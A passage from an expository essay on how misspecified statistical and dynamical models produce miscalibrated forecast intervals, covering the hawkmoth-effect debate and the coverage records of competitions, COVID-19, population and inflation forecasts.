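Ordinary likelihood formulas and the posterior both give the stated variance, because they use only the curvature. In a well-specified model, A equals B and the formulas agree. A and B are equal because the model's probabilities add up to one for every θ. Differentiating that sum twice shows that the average squared slope equals the average curvature when both are averaged over the model's own distribution. When the data come from another distribution, the two can differ.

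For the half-day model, A is 8.8 and B is 11.8, so the stated standard error is about 14% too small and the 90% interval contains the best-fitting value about 84% of the time. In the random walk with correlated shocks from the previous section, B must also include the covariances between observations, which make it about three times as large as A in a long record.

When the model is wrong, its intervals can be too narrow or too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a normal model that fixes the variance at 1 and fits only the mean. If the data have a standard deviation of 2, the 90% interval covers the true mean 59% of the time. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5, it covers the mean 99.9% of the time. The coverage approaches zero as the true variance grows.

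Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data*, used a similar example with the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than the normal. The real distribution was centred at 1 and four times as wide as the model's. The model's only parameter was its centre, and the best-fitting value was 1, so the estimates converged to the correct centre. But A is about 0.12 and B about 0.76, so the true standard error is about 2.5 times the stated one. With 50 observations, the true standard error is 1.03 and the stated one is 0.41. In theory, a nominal 95% interval would therefore cover the centre only about 56% of the time, and in 500 simulated data sets it covered the centre 55% of the time. More data would not improve the coverage because the stated and true variances shrink at the same rate.

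The example is extreme because the model's scale was fixed. If the forecaster had fitted the scale too, the model would have been well specified. The forecasts are even worse than the estimates. With plenty of data, the model's 90% interval for the next observation would be the centre ± 2.94, which contains only about 35% of outcomes. Correcting the standard error of the centre would barely improve that coverage, because most of the missing spread comes from the noise.

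Wang and colleagues also tested a less obvious error, in a model where each value on a square grid depends on its neighbours. The true weights were 0.1 for horizontal neighbours, 0.2 for vertical ones and 0.05 for diagonal ones, but the fitted model forced the horizontal and vertical weights to be equal. As the grid grew from 20 × 20 to 70 × 70, the average width of the 95% interval for the shared weight fell from 0.11 to 0.03, and its coverage of the value that best fits the wrong model fell from 90% to 18%. Coverage should have stayed roughly constant if only the width had been wrong, so the intervals were probably also slightly off-centre, which mattered little while they were wide.

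### Right on average

Errors in different groups of cases can cancel, as with Hamill's three students, and fitting alone can cause this. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts the centre of each outcome's distribution, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in half the cases and 1.5 in the other half. The model assumes one standard deviation for all cases. The variances are 0.25 and 2.25, so the fitted variance approaches their average, 1.25, and the fitted standard deviation approaches 1.12. The 90% interval is then ±1.84 in every case.

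| Stated coverage | Calm cases | Volatile cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 38% | 63% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 78% | 89% |
| 99% | 100% | 95% | 97% |

The 90% intervals are more than twice as wide as necessary in calm cases, and in volatile cases they miss the outcome more than twice as often as stated. A forecaster who checks only the 90% intervals over all cases will find almost nothing wrong. That good result is partly luck, as the other rows show. With a long record, a check at 50% or 99% could reveal the error, but not which cases were volatile.

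This agreement on average has a general explanation. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that in linear regression with normal noise, the best-fitting variance equals the average squared error of the best-fitting predictions, even if the noise varies or the true relation is not a straight line.

The consequences depend on how the calm and volatile cases are arranged. If each step of a random walk is calm or volatile at random, the 90% interval for the total change over ten steps covers the outcome about 90% of the time, because most ten-step periods contain both. If volatile steps come in long spells, the same interval covers only 78% of outcomes during a volatile spell, and this is the coverage someone would get if they needed the forecast mainly in a crisis.

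### A variable left out

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, studied a more common kind of misspecification, leaving out a variable that affects the outcome. They began with a correct model, a linear regression with 20 coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution and a known noise variance of 4. They fitted it to 30 observations, tested the 90% forecast intervals on 300 new observations, and averaged the results over ten runs. They repeated this with 21 priors for the coefficients, centred on the whole numbers from −10 to 10. Then they added another variable, with a coefficient of 1 or 3, to the process that generated the data but left it out of the fitted model.

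The ordinary Bayesian intervals fell short of 90% coverage in every setting. Melev and Kauermann also adjusted the intervals using 30 further observations, which restored 90% coverage when the missing coefficient was 1 but not when it was 3.

These results are hard to attribute to the omitted variable, because coverage was already too low before the omission. With the most extreme priors, coverage fell to about 50% even with the correct equations. A bad prior has a large effect when there are 20 coefficients and only 30 observations, and it violates the premise about parameter uncertainty rather than the one about the model's form. Even the prior centred on zero gave coverage below 90%. That prior was wider than the distribution the coefficients came from, so an exact calculation should have given slightly more than 90% on average. Chance variation over ten runs or numerical error may explain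 the difference.

To separate the two effects, suppose there are enough data to make the prior irrelevant, and the omitted variable has a standard normal distribution like the others. Omitting it raises the real noise variance from 4 to 5 if its coefficient is 1, and to 13 if its coefficient is 3. Intervals that still use a variance of 4 cover 86% and 64% of outcomes, respectively.

This overconfidence arises only because the model fixes the variance at 4. An omitted variable that is normal and unrelated to the others acts as additional noise, so a fitted variance would have approached 5 or 13, and coverage would have returned to 90%. The forecaster would lose only sharpness, and with an omitted variable whose coefficient is 3, the intervals would be 80% wider than those of someone who had measured the variable.

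Omitting a variable is more dangerous when it is correlated with one in the model. Suppose the outcome equals x + 3z plus noise of variance 4, where x and z each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the forecaster observes only x. The best-fitting coefficient of x is then 2.5 instead of 1, because x also helps predict z. For forecasting, 2.5 is the right value as long as the correlation lasts. If the correlation later disappears, the 90% intervals cover only 83% of outcomes overall, and about 59% when x equals 3. The equation for the outcome has not changed, but the best-fitting coefficient has, because in a wrong model it also depends on the conditions under which the data arose.

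### When Bayesian regression misses the best predictor

In the examples so far, the fit found the best available parameter unless two were equally good. Grünwald and van Ommen constructed a regression in which Bayesian fitting fails to do this even with a lot of data. For each observation, they tossed a fair coin. On tails, they drew a set of features from standard normal distributions and set the outcome to 0.1 times the sum of the first four features, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. On heads, they set all the features and the outcome to zero, which gave an easy point lying exactly on the true regression line.

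The forecaster could choose one regression or average over several. The regressions used different numbers of features, up to 50 in one experiment and 100 in another, and each assumed that the noise variance was the same for every observation. The best available choice used the first four features with the correct coefficients, so it correctly predicted the mean of every outcome's distribution. Its noise variance was 1/40, the average over both kinds of point.

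Standard Bayesian fitting instead gave most of the probability to models with many useless features. The predictions were poor, and the actual squared errors were larger than the models predicted. The fit recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed more data with 100 possible features than with 50. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the easy points and used constant noise with the same average variance, Bayesian fitting performed excellently. Cross-validation and two common criteria for choosing a model also had serious problems when the data included the easy points.

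This happens because an average of several wrong models can describe the data better than any one of them. In a regression, uncertainty about the coefficients adds more to the forecast variance when the features are large, and almost nothing at an easy point, where the features are all zero. A model with many poorly known coefficients therefore gives narrow forecasts at the easy points and wide ones elsewhere. This resembles the real pattern of noise, which none of the regressions can reproduce with fixed coefficients. These models get more posterior weight because they give higher probability to the observed outcomes, even though they predict the centre worse. Grünwald and van Ommen call this phenomenon "hypercompression" in the version of their paper published in 2017.

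The theorems on convergence to the best-fitting wrong parameter still hold, but they need stronger conditions than the corresponding theorems for correct models, and this regression does not meet them. The simulations suggest but do not prove that Bayesian fitting would never recover with infinitely many features. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their design as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. But data with uneven noise and many candidate variables are common, and the example contains no outliers that would alert a forecaster. As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen propose giving the data less weight in the posterior. A later section covers this and similar corrections.

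### When a wrong model does no harm

The consequences of misspecification can range from fundamental to nonexistent, according to the description of White's *Estimation, Inference and Specification Analysis*. A wrong model is harmless when the forecast depends only on features the model gets right. For a forecast interval, these include the features that determine its width.

Suppose the forecaster has fitted the half-day model to a very long record and uses it to predict the next year. The model correctly predicts an average of about 256 wet half-days. Its 90% interval for the year's total contains the outcome only about 84% of the time, because wet halves tend to fall on the same day, which makes the total more variable than the model predicts. For the number of completely wet days, the 90% interval runs from about 34 to 55, but the real average is 73, so the interval contains the outcome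 only about 1% of the time. A reservoir manager who needs only the average share of wet half-days could safely use this model, but a builder who loses money on every completely wet day could not.

A model's intervals can also be correct for one parameter and too narrow for another. If a forecaster fits a normal distribution to the calm-and-volatile noise, with calm and volatile cases arriving at random, A equals B for the mean, so the 90% interval for the mean is correct in a large sample. For the variance, B is almost twice A because the mixture produces more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the 90% interval covers the true variance only 76% of the time.

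Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, found that this problem remains even in a method that does not require a full model with a prior. The method uses a forecasting rule to simulate a long continuation of the observed data. It then calculates the quantity of interest, such as a mean or a quantile, from the observed and simulated values together. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for the quantity. Frazier and Wang showed that the forecasting rule entirely determines the width of this distribution. If the rule misses a relevant feature of the data, coverage can be 100% or arbitrarily close to zero.

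They recommend a posterior predictive check of the quantity in question. For the half-day model, this quantity could be the number of days that are wet throughout. 100 days of data would typically include about 20 such days, while the fitted model would usually produce between 7 and 18.

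## How far can a small error in the equations mislead a probability forecast?

A small error in an equation often does little harm. If the drift of a random walk is wrong by 0.01 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 2, the forecast 100 steps ahead is off by 1, which is small compared with the combined shocks' standard deviation of 20. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, and an error in the equations can outgrow the spread of the ensemble. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, built an example in which this happens within eight steps. They concluded that even the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's probability forecasts, which other philosophers have disputed since.

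### Two nearly identical fish ponds

The example concerns the fish in a pond. Their density x is a share of the maximum the pond can hold, so it lies between 0 and 1, and it changes once a week. The forecaster uses the logistic map, a standard equation for population growth:

xₜ₊₁ = 4xₜ(1 − xₜ)

The real population follows a slightly different equation with a fourth power in it:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε) · 4xₜ(1 − xₜ) + ε · (16/5) · (xₜ − 2xₜ³ + xₜ⁴), with ε = 0.1.

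If y is the model's value for next week, the second equation simplifies to a true value of y − 0.02·y(1 − y). The error is largest when y is 0.5, where it is only 0.005, so the two curves are hard to tell apart on a chart.

Neither equation has random terms, so the ensemble represents only uncertainty about the starting value. Frigg and colleagues drew a true starting value at random and chose 1,024 ensemble members consistent with it. They ran every member through both maps and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal bins. The ensemble from the true map is the best possible forecast from imprecise observations, as in Smith's perfect model scenario.

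The two distributions overlapped well after two and four weeks but barely overlapped after eight. The real population stayed within the ensemble from the true map throughout, while the forecaster's ensemble assigned almost no probability to the density that occurred and high probabilities to other densities.

That starting value might have been unlucky, so Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation with 2,048 random starting distributions. They measured the difference between each pair of forecasts by the relative entropy,

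S = the sum over all bins of p · ln(p / q),

where p is the share of the model's members in a bin and q is the share of the true map's members. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, except that the weights now come from the model instead of from reality. Because the formula breaks down when q is zero, Frigg and colleagues gave each empty bin a probability of 1/32,768, which limits the score to about 10.4. A model ensemble spread evenly over nine bins that the true ensemble leaves empty would score 8.2, and the disjoint pair in their first example scored 8.23.

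At week eight, only about a quarter of the 2,048 pairs agreed reasonably well. Almost half scored 7 or more, which happens only when a large share of the model's members lie where the true ensemble has few or none. Frigg and colleagues considered these pairs as badly separated as the first one.

### When the error outgrows the spread

Following a single population that starts at 0.3 makes the mechanism visible.

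| Week | Model from 0.3 | Truth from 0.3 | Gap | Model from 0.29963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.003 | 0.839 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 | 0.002 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 | 0.025 | 0.345 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 | 0.102 | 0.347 |

In the logistic map, a small error doubles every week on average. The wrong equation adds a new error each week, which then grows just as an error in the starting value would.

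Suppose the forecaster has measured the starting density to within 0.0001. At week four, the model's ensemble and the true map's ensemble both still lie entirely in the lowest of the 32 bins, so a histogram would show perfect agreement. By week eight, the model's ensemble runs from 0.42 to 0.48 and the true map's from 0.32 to 0.37, so the two no longer overlap.

The last column of the table shows that the model stays within 0.003 of the true path for all eight weeks if it starts at 0.29963 instead of 0.3. A wider ensemble, covering every starting value from 0.2995 to 0.3005, would include this path. At week eight its members would range from 0.31 to 0.59, which includes the true value of 0.345. The forecast therefore fails because the ensemble is too narrow to allow for the error in the equation. More precise measurements of the starting density would narrow the ensemble further, and could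 replace a wide forecast range with a narrow one that misses the true value.

The forecast is most misleading at middle horizons. In the first few weeks the error is still small, and in the long run both ensembles spread out over the whole range. Frigg and colleagues found that by weeks 16 and 32 the two distributions looked similar again, and both resembled the long-run distribution of the logistic map. By then the forecast is no longer misleading, but it gives almost no information about the particular pond.

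Frigg and colleagues warn against relying on this recovery elsewhere. They have not proved it even for their own pair of maps, and they see no reason why similar equations should generally have similar long-run distributions. A system such as the climate, whose conditions keep changing, may not have a fixed long-run distribution.

### The casino that used the model's odds

At week four the two distributions looked close enough to be useful. To test whether they were, Frigg and colleagues imagined the forecaster opening a casino where customers bet on which bin the population will be in four weeks later. A winning bet pays the reciprocal of the model's probability, so a bin with a probability of 1/4 pays £4 for every £1 staked. If the probabilities are right, these odds are fair and neither side gains on average.

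Nine customers arrived with £1,000 each and knew no more about the pond than the casino did. In every round, the first bet 10% of their wealth on events to which the model gave a probability above 1/2, the second on events between 1/4 and 1/2, the third on events between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on down to the ninth, who bet on events with a probability of at most 1/256. After 2,500 rounds of the first game, seven of the nine had increased their wealth at least tenfold, and the other two were broke.

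Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1,000,000 and ran the game from each of the 2,048 starting distributions. The casino failed after a few rounds in most runs and never survived beyond 40.

Fair odds would almost never have produced this result. The customers' combined wealth starts at £9,000 and has to reach £1,009,000 to ruin the casino. In a fair game, the chance of this is at most 9,000/1,009,000, or 0.9%, however long they play. Of 2,048 casinos with correct odds, we would expect no more than about 18 to fail.

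Small errors cost the casino so much because a bet on an unlikely event has a large payout. Suppose the model gives one bin a probability of 1/200 when the true chance is 1/50, and gives another 1/50 when the true chance is 1/200. At the model's odds, a £1 bet returns an average of £4 on the first bin and 25p on the second. A customer who bets equally on both more than doubles their money on average, even though the casino's two errors are equal and opposite.

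The casino therefore severely tests the probabilities of rare events, which are also the hardest to estimate from 1,024 members. An insurer who covers rare disasters faces the same test. But someone who only wants to know whether the pond will be more than half full could do quite well with the same four-week forecast.

The casino can protect itself by limiting its payouts. Frigg and colleagues tried a rule under which it treats every event as at least 5% likely, so no bet pays more than £20 for £1. Only two of the customers still made money with this 5% minimum, one did with 10%, and none did with 20%. But the limits give customers worse odds. With the 20% minimum, someone who bets £1 on each of the 32 bins pays £32 and gets back at most £5. The adjusted numbers also no longer add up to one, so they are not probabilities. Frigg and colleagues accepted this, and argued that people who know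 their model is wrong should not hold beliefs that obey the ordinary laws of probability.

### Uncertain starting values and uncertain equations

Frigg and colleagues used the pond to contrast two limits on prediction. The first is the familiar butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in the starting value leads to a very different future. An ensemble started from many possible values can represent this uncertainty if the equations are right. The second limit comes from errors in the equations. Erica Thompson named it the hawkmoth effect in 2013, partly because hawkmoths are better camouflaged than butterflies. In *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, Thompson and Smith describe it as the possibility that equations arbitrarily close to the correct ones still have solutions that are not close to the correct solutions.

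This second limit remains even when the forecaster knows the exact starting value. In the table, the model and the real population both start at exactly 0.3 but still diverge.

Frigg and colleagues argued that forecasters cannot treat the equations like the starting value by applying Bayesian model averaging to every possible model. A starting density is a number between 0 and 1, but nobody can say what the set of all possible models contains. Even if someone could, there is no standard way to spread probability over a space of functions, and an arbitrary choice would not represent the forecaster's actual uncertainty. In practice forecasters can only average the models they have, so they face the M-open problem in a setting where a very small error in the equations is enough to make a forecast misleading.

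### Structural stability

A single pond provides little evidence about other systems. To argue that the problem is general, Frigg and colleagues used a branch of mathematics that studies how a system's behaviour changes when its equations change slightly.

Let f be the true map and g a model close to it, in its slopes as well as its values. The map f is structurally stable if, for every g that is close enough, there is a continuous and reversible rearrangement h of the possible states such that

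h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x.

We can picture the paths of the true system as drawn on a rubber sheet. If f is structurally stable, stretching and squeezing the sheet without tearing it turns these paths into the paths of the model. When Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced the idea for two-dimensional systems in 1937, they also required that this deformation, h, move every point by less than any distance we choose, provided the change in the equations is small enough.

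With that extra requirement, structural stability means that the error in the equations behaves like a small error in the starting value, which a wide enough ensemble can represent. Applying the equation n times shows that a model started at h(x) arrives at h(fⁿ(x)) after n steps, which is close to the true state fⁿ(x). The model therefore stays close to the true path forever if it starts at h(x) instead of x. For the pond, starting at 0.29963 kept the model close to the true path, but only for the eight weeks in the table.

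Maurício Peixoto proved in 1962 that structurally stable systems are common in two dimensions. On a large class of surfaces, every smooth system has a structurally stable one arbitrarily close to it. But Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems in higher dimensions have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues also cite an argument by Kevin Judd and Leonard Smith that if a model's equations differ from the true ones, none of its paths is consistent with the observations.

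They concluded that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model should first argue that it is structurally stable. Their reasoning assumes that the probability forecasts of a model and an unstable true system will drift further and further apart. They called this a plausibility assumption and knew of no rigorous proof.

### Stability is a very strict standard

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, criticized this gap in the argument. They pointed out that structural stability is a very demanding property, so its absence implies little. A system lacks it if, however close we look, we can find even one nearby system whose paths cannot be obtained by stretching the original system's paths. All the other nearby systems might behave almost identically to the original. The modern definition also contains no distances or speeds, so a forecaster cannot use it to work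 out how large an error will become or when.

A slightly wrong model can still forecast well when the true system is not structurally stable. Suppose a quantity never changes, but a model has it shrink by 0.1% at each step. In the model, every state eventually approaches zero. No continuous stretching of the space of states can turn the true system's paths into the model's, so the true system is not structurally stable. Yet ten steps ahead, the model's forecast is only about 1% too low. The example is linear, which supports Nabergall and colleagues' remark that structural stability has nothing in particular to do with nonlinearity. Their own example is the solar system, which astronomers predict extremely well although it is not structurally stable.

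Structural stability does not guarantee a good forecast either. Some chaotic systems, such as Arnold's cat map, are structurally stable, but if we start the map and a slightly altered version from the same point, their trajectories still separate exponentially. An ensemble that is too narrow would fail here as it does in the pond.

The theorems also do not show that structurally unstable systems are typical. Saying that most systems are structurally unstable would require a way to measure sets of systems, and no natural one exists. Smale proved that some regions of the space of systems contain no structurally stable systems, but his proof does not establish how much of the space stable systems fill or whether the models scientists use lie in those regions.

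Nabergall and colleagues add that the pond example cannot illustrate the theorems, which apply only to maps that can be run backwards. The logistic map can't be run backwards, because densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84 the next week. Wider definitions of structural stability include such maps, but under one of them the logistic map is structurally stable for many values of its coefficient.

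### Is the pond a special case?

If the theorems do not establish that the problem is common, the argument has to rely more on the pond example. Nabergall and colleagues proved two theorems to show that the example cannot provide that support. The first theorem is that we can mix a small amount of any other map into the model and keep the largest one-step error as small as we like. The maps close to the model by this measure therefore include some that diverge from it quickly and others that hardly diverge at all. Nabergall and colleagues also saw no reason to think that the fourth-power term resembles the errors that climate scientists actually make.

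This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about climate models from the pond, but the pond forecast can fail without an unusual error. Suppose the true map is 3.98x(1 − x), so the forecaster only has the coefficient slightly wrong. The largest one-step error is again 0.005. Starting from 0.3, the true density at week eight is 0.289 instead of the model's 0.448, a larger gap than in the original example. In a map that doubles small errors every week, most small changes to the equation will eventually have similar effects. However, a forecaster can include uncertainty about a coefficient in the ensemble, but is unlikely to think of the fourth-power term.

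The second theorem concerns polynomials whose coefficients are large but whose values are tiny between 0 and 1. For example, x⁵⁰ − x⁵¹ has coefficients of 1 and −1 but never exceeds 0.0073 in that range. Nabergall and colleagues argue that the change to the pond's equation is of this kind, a large change that looks small. To support this, they plot the change from −2 to 3, where it becomes enormous.

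This objection is much weaker. Fish density cannot be below 0 or above 1, so the behaviour of the equations outside that range is irrelevant. Within it, the slopes of the two maps also agree to within 2% everywhere, which answers the worry that maps with similar values may have very different slopes. (Nabergall and colleagues' formula for the gap between the maps also contains an algebraic slip. It gives the right maximum but places it at a density of 0.5, where the two maps in fact agree exactly.)

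William Goodwin and Eric Winsberg had earlier questioned whether the pond example applies to the climate. Their *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016) treated the case as an argument by analogy and looked for differences that limit it. One is that climate projections do not try to predict the state of the atmosphere on a given day from its state today. Projections estimate how long-run averages will change under a given influence, such as rising greenhouse gases, and are meant to be independent of the starting state, as Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg explain in *An antidote for hawkmoths* (2017), an earlier draft of their paper. The disjoint ensembles at week eight are therefore the wrong comparison, and the similar ones at week 32 are more relevant.

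This distinction removes only one source of error. A wrong equation can also have the wrong long-run average, or respond wrongly to an outside influence, as Palmer and Weisheimer's twisted channels did. Such an error can mislead a forecast even if chaos does not amplify it, and the pond experiment does not show how common such errors are.

### What the two sides still dispute

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintained that the objections of Winsberg and his co-workers fail. They restated their position that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error places limits in principle on the model's ability to produce probabilities fit for decisions. This claim is narrower than the central claim of 2014, which concerned any nonlinear model with the slightest structural error. It still requires a link between structural instability and bad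 probabilities, and the example of the slowly shrinking quantity shows that instability alone does not make the probabilities bad at every horizon.

In *Climate modelling and structural stability*, Lam (2021) observed that both sides of this debate accept that structural error can be a serious problem in some cases. They disagree mainly about how widespread it is and what structural stability has to do with it. Lam argues that structural stability is relevant because a qualitative difference between a model and the true climate can matter even without a measure of its size. For example, if the true climate can settle into a state that the model does not have, some of the model's projections may be useless for planning. Lam thinks scientists should check that the particular forecast they need is stable enough for its purpose, rather than reject every model that lacks structural stability,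 which might disqualify most climate models.

Nabergall and colleagues similarly ask for evidence case by case. They report that climate modellers usually find that small changes to a model have small effects on its results, but they also list exceptions. Adding chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds to an atmospheric model allows an ozone hole to form, which no change in the starting values could have produced. Some climate models predict that a major Atlantic current will collapse as the world warms, while others with similar descriptions of how the ocean mixes do not.

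A forecaster at the pond could have gathered this kind of evidence quickly. If almost half of the eight-week ensembles miss the true distribution, roughly half of the outcomes will fall far from the ensemble members, and 20 past forecasts would be enough to reveal a serious problem. The forecaster would still not know from this record which of the next forecasts to distrust. Frigg and colleagues stress this difficulty, though they allow that it may be less serious in systems that keep returning to similar states. The experiment is therefore a much stronger warning about forecasts that nobody has been able to test over the full period they cover than about those that can be checked. Frigg and Smith have criticized one such untested case, the detailed projections of the British climate for the late twenty-first century.

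### Hurricane Sandy and the weather record

Real weather forecasts can show how much small differences between models matter. In October 2012, seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck the east coast of the United States, the ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts accurately predicted that it would come ashore in the New York area, while the ensemble from the American National Centers for Environmental Prediction predicted that it would move out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues use the case as an example of model differences that mattered more than uncertainty about the starting state.

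The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the equations, because the two centres also estimate the starting state differently. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run each model from the other's starting state. But each ensemble was supposed to account for uncertainty about the starting state, so someone who read only the American ensemble would still have been misled about the range of possible tracks. Comparing it with a second model exposed uncertainty that adding more members to it would not have.

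The longer record of weather forecasting is more encouraging. Nabergall and colleagues report that meteorologists widely accept that errors in the models contribute more to the growth of forecast errors than errors in the starting state do. They argue that forecasts would otherwise be improving more slowly, since much of the improvement comes from better descriptions of physical processes. Thompson (2013) warned on a conference poster that, because of the hawkmoth effect, better descriptions of these processes may not always lead to better simulations. That may be true of particular changes to a model, but on the whole weather models have produced better forecasts as they have moved closer to the real atmosphere, even though they remain wrong.

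A forecast can be useful even if its probabilities are inaccurate. In *Integrating Information, Misinformation and Desire*, a chapter on managing weather risk in the energy industry, Smith (2015) wrote that probabilistic weather forecasts contained too much information to ignore but not enough for anyone to act on them safely as probabilities. Smith proposed using them only for tasks in which they had proved informative. For example, an energy company might use a forecast to judge whether the next one is likely to be warmer or colder, without relying on its stated chance of a rare frost.

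## How often have published forecast intervals contained the outcome?

Only a record of past outcomes can show which tasks a forecast is good for, and several fields now have long records. Forecasters computed the intervals directly from a fitted model in some of these records, and in others set the width by judgement or from the errors of earlier forecasts.

### Forecasting competitions

Spyros Makridakis and his co-workers run the M competitions, in which forecasters extend a large number of series, many of them economic, and the organizers compare the forecasts with observations they held back. In *Confidence intervals*, Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) examined the intervals for 1,001 series from the first competition. About the expected share of the observations used for fitting fell outside the intervals, but the share was much higher for the held-back observations in the great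 majority of series, horizons and methods.

freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016) gives figures for the 3,003 series of the third competition, using intervals that came straight from two standard software functions. One function uses exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values that gives recent ones more weight. Its 80% intervals contained 75% of the outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 90%, so at the higher level there were twice as many misses as there should have been. The other function predicts each value from earlier values and earlier errors, and its 80% intervals contained 74%.

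Coverage also depends on the kind of series. *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* (freerangestats.info) reports that exponential smoothing reached or exceeded the stated coverage for seasonal series in a tourism forecasting competition. For non-seasonal series, coverage was too low in all three competitions examined, even with a trial method designed to give wider intervals.

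The fourth competition, M4, evaluated both intervals and single-value forecasts for 100,000 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018, *The M4 Competition*). The horizons ran to 6 years for yearly series, 8 quarters for quarterly ones and 18 months for monthly ones. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) describe an entry that came very close to its stated coverage. They held back the end of the data they had been given and used it to set the width of their 90% intervals. On the outcomes the organisers had held back, coverage across all series was within 0.7 percentage points of 90%. Coverage was worst for the hourly series, where it missed the target by 4.8 points.

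Castle and colleagues later developed a better formula, whose 95% intervals contained the outcome between 94.5% and 95.5% of the time. The outcomes were already public by then, so the original entry is the more reliable test.

### COVID-19 in the United States

From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and individuals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts from 28 models, made one to four weeks ahead, with the weekly deaths that the 50 states reported over 79 weeks. For the median model, the 95% intervals contained the outcome 79% of the time. Coverage ranged from 31% to 93% across models, and only three reached 90%.

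The combined forecast was one of those three. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals contained 53%. A deliberately naive model, which centred each forecast on the latest week's deaths and based the width on past week-to-week changes, had similar coverage, at 88% and 51%. But the combined forecast's intervals were much narrower, and its error was 39% lower on a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses.

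Coverage could be poor during a wave even when it was good on average. In selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained at least 95% but were very wide. The forecasts tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling.

Forecasts of cases did worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts, again for one to four weeks ahead. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at the national, state or county level. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the combined forecast in December 2021. In the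 last set it posted, the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

Only one team had at least 90% coverage at all three levels. It chose the weights for its component models by hand each week. It stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record leaves out two of the hardest periods.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because reported cases give some warning of them. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* found that in 2021 nearly every approach had better coverage for deaths than for cases. It also found that the combined model forecast generally had wider intervals than the human forecasts.

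### Population and inflation

Demographers at the United Nations publish high and low variants around their main population projection. They choose these by judgement and attach no probability to the range between them, so it has no stated coverage to compare with the results. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) checked nine rounds of projections against the actual populations of 1965 to 1995. For the world, the range contained the outcome 70% of the time. It contained only half of the outcomes at 5 or 10 years ahead, but almost all of them at 15 years or more. For seven large regions, the share was under 20% at 5 years and rose to 40% at 20 years or more.

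The judgemental range contained the outcome more often at longer horizons, whereas intervals from the fitted random walk with neglected correlation contained it less often. The judgemental range was too narrow for short-run fluctuations, but many of these cancel over longer periods. World projections also benefit because regional errors partly cancel when they are added.

Ranges set by judgement can also be inconsistent with each other. In its 1992 projections for 2050, the US Census Bureau gave a range of ±26% for the working-age population and ±27% for the elderly, but only ±3% for the ratio of the two. The ratio's range was so narrow because the high scenario raised both numbers and the low scenario lowered both, which assumes that the two errors are almost perfectly correlated. If the errors had been independent, the range for the ratio would have been roughly ±37%.

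The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show bands of probability around a central path. Its staff produce them by combining several models with their own judgement and that of the committee that sets interest rates. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) states that inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. The 90% interval of a normal distribution centred on such a forecast would have had to run from about −5% to 11% to include the peak. An interval that wide would have been nearly useless for setting interest rates.

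The misses continued for more than a year. In February 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 2.1%, and in August it raised that forecast to 4.0%, according to the economics consultancy Cebr (2022). Inflation reached 5.1% in November (Bank of England, 2021), and the following February the Bank raised its forecast of the peak to 7¼% (Cebr, 2022).

Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes a deputy governor who, in November 2022, described the upward skew in the fan chart as historically large and said it represented the risk of persistent inflation. The Bank had used its judgement to widen the upper part of the fan, but only when inflation was close to its peak.

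Relying on a model without judgement would probably not have helped. The Bank compared its central forecasts with those of two statistical models, an economic model run mechanically, and outside forecasters. All of them became less accurate after 2020, and none would have outperformed the Bank over the past decade.

### Weather models that learn from data

Some new weather models are neural networks fitted to decades of past weather. The latest kind generates ensembles directly, which makes it a fitted stochastic model with very many parameters. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's FGN, one such model. FGN takes two successive states of the atmosphere and 32 random numbers, and produces the state six hours later. Repeating this step gives a 15-day forecast, and different random numbers give different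 ensemble members. To represent uncertainty about the model itself, the researchers trained four networks separately and took a quarter of the members from each.

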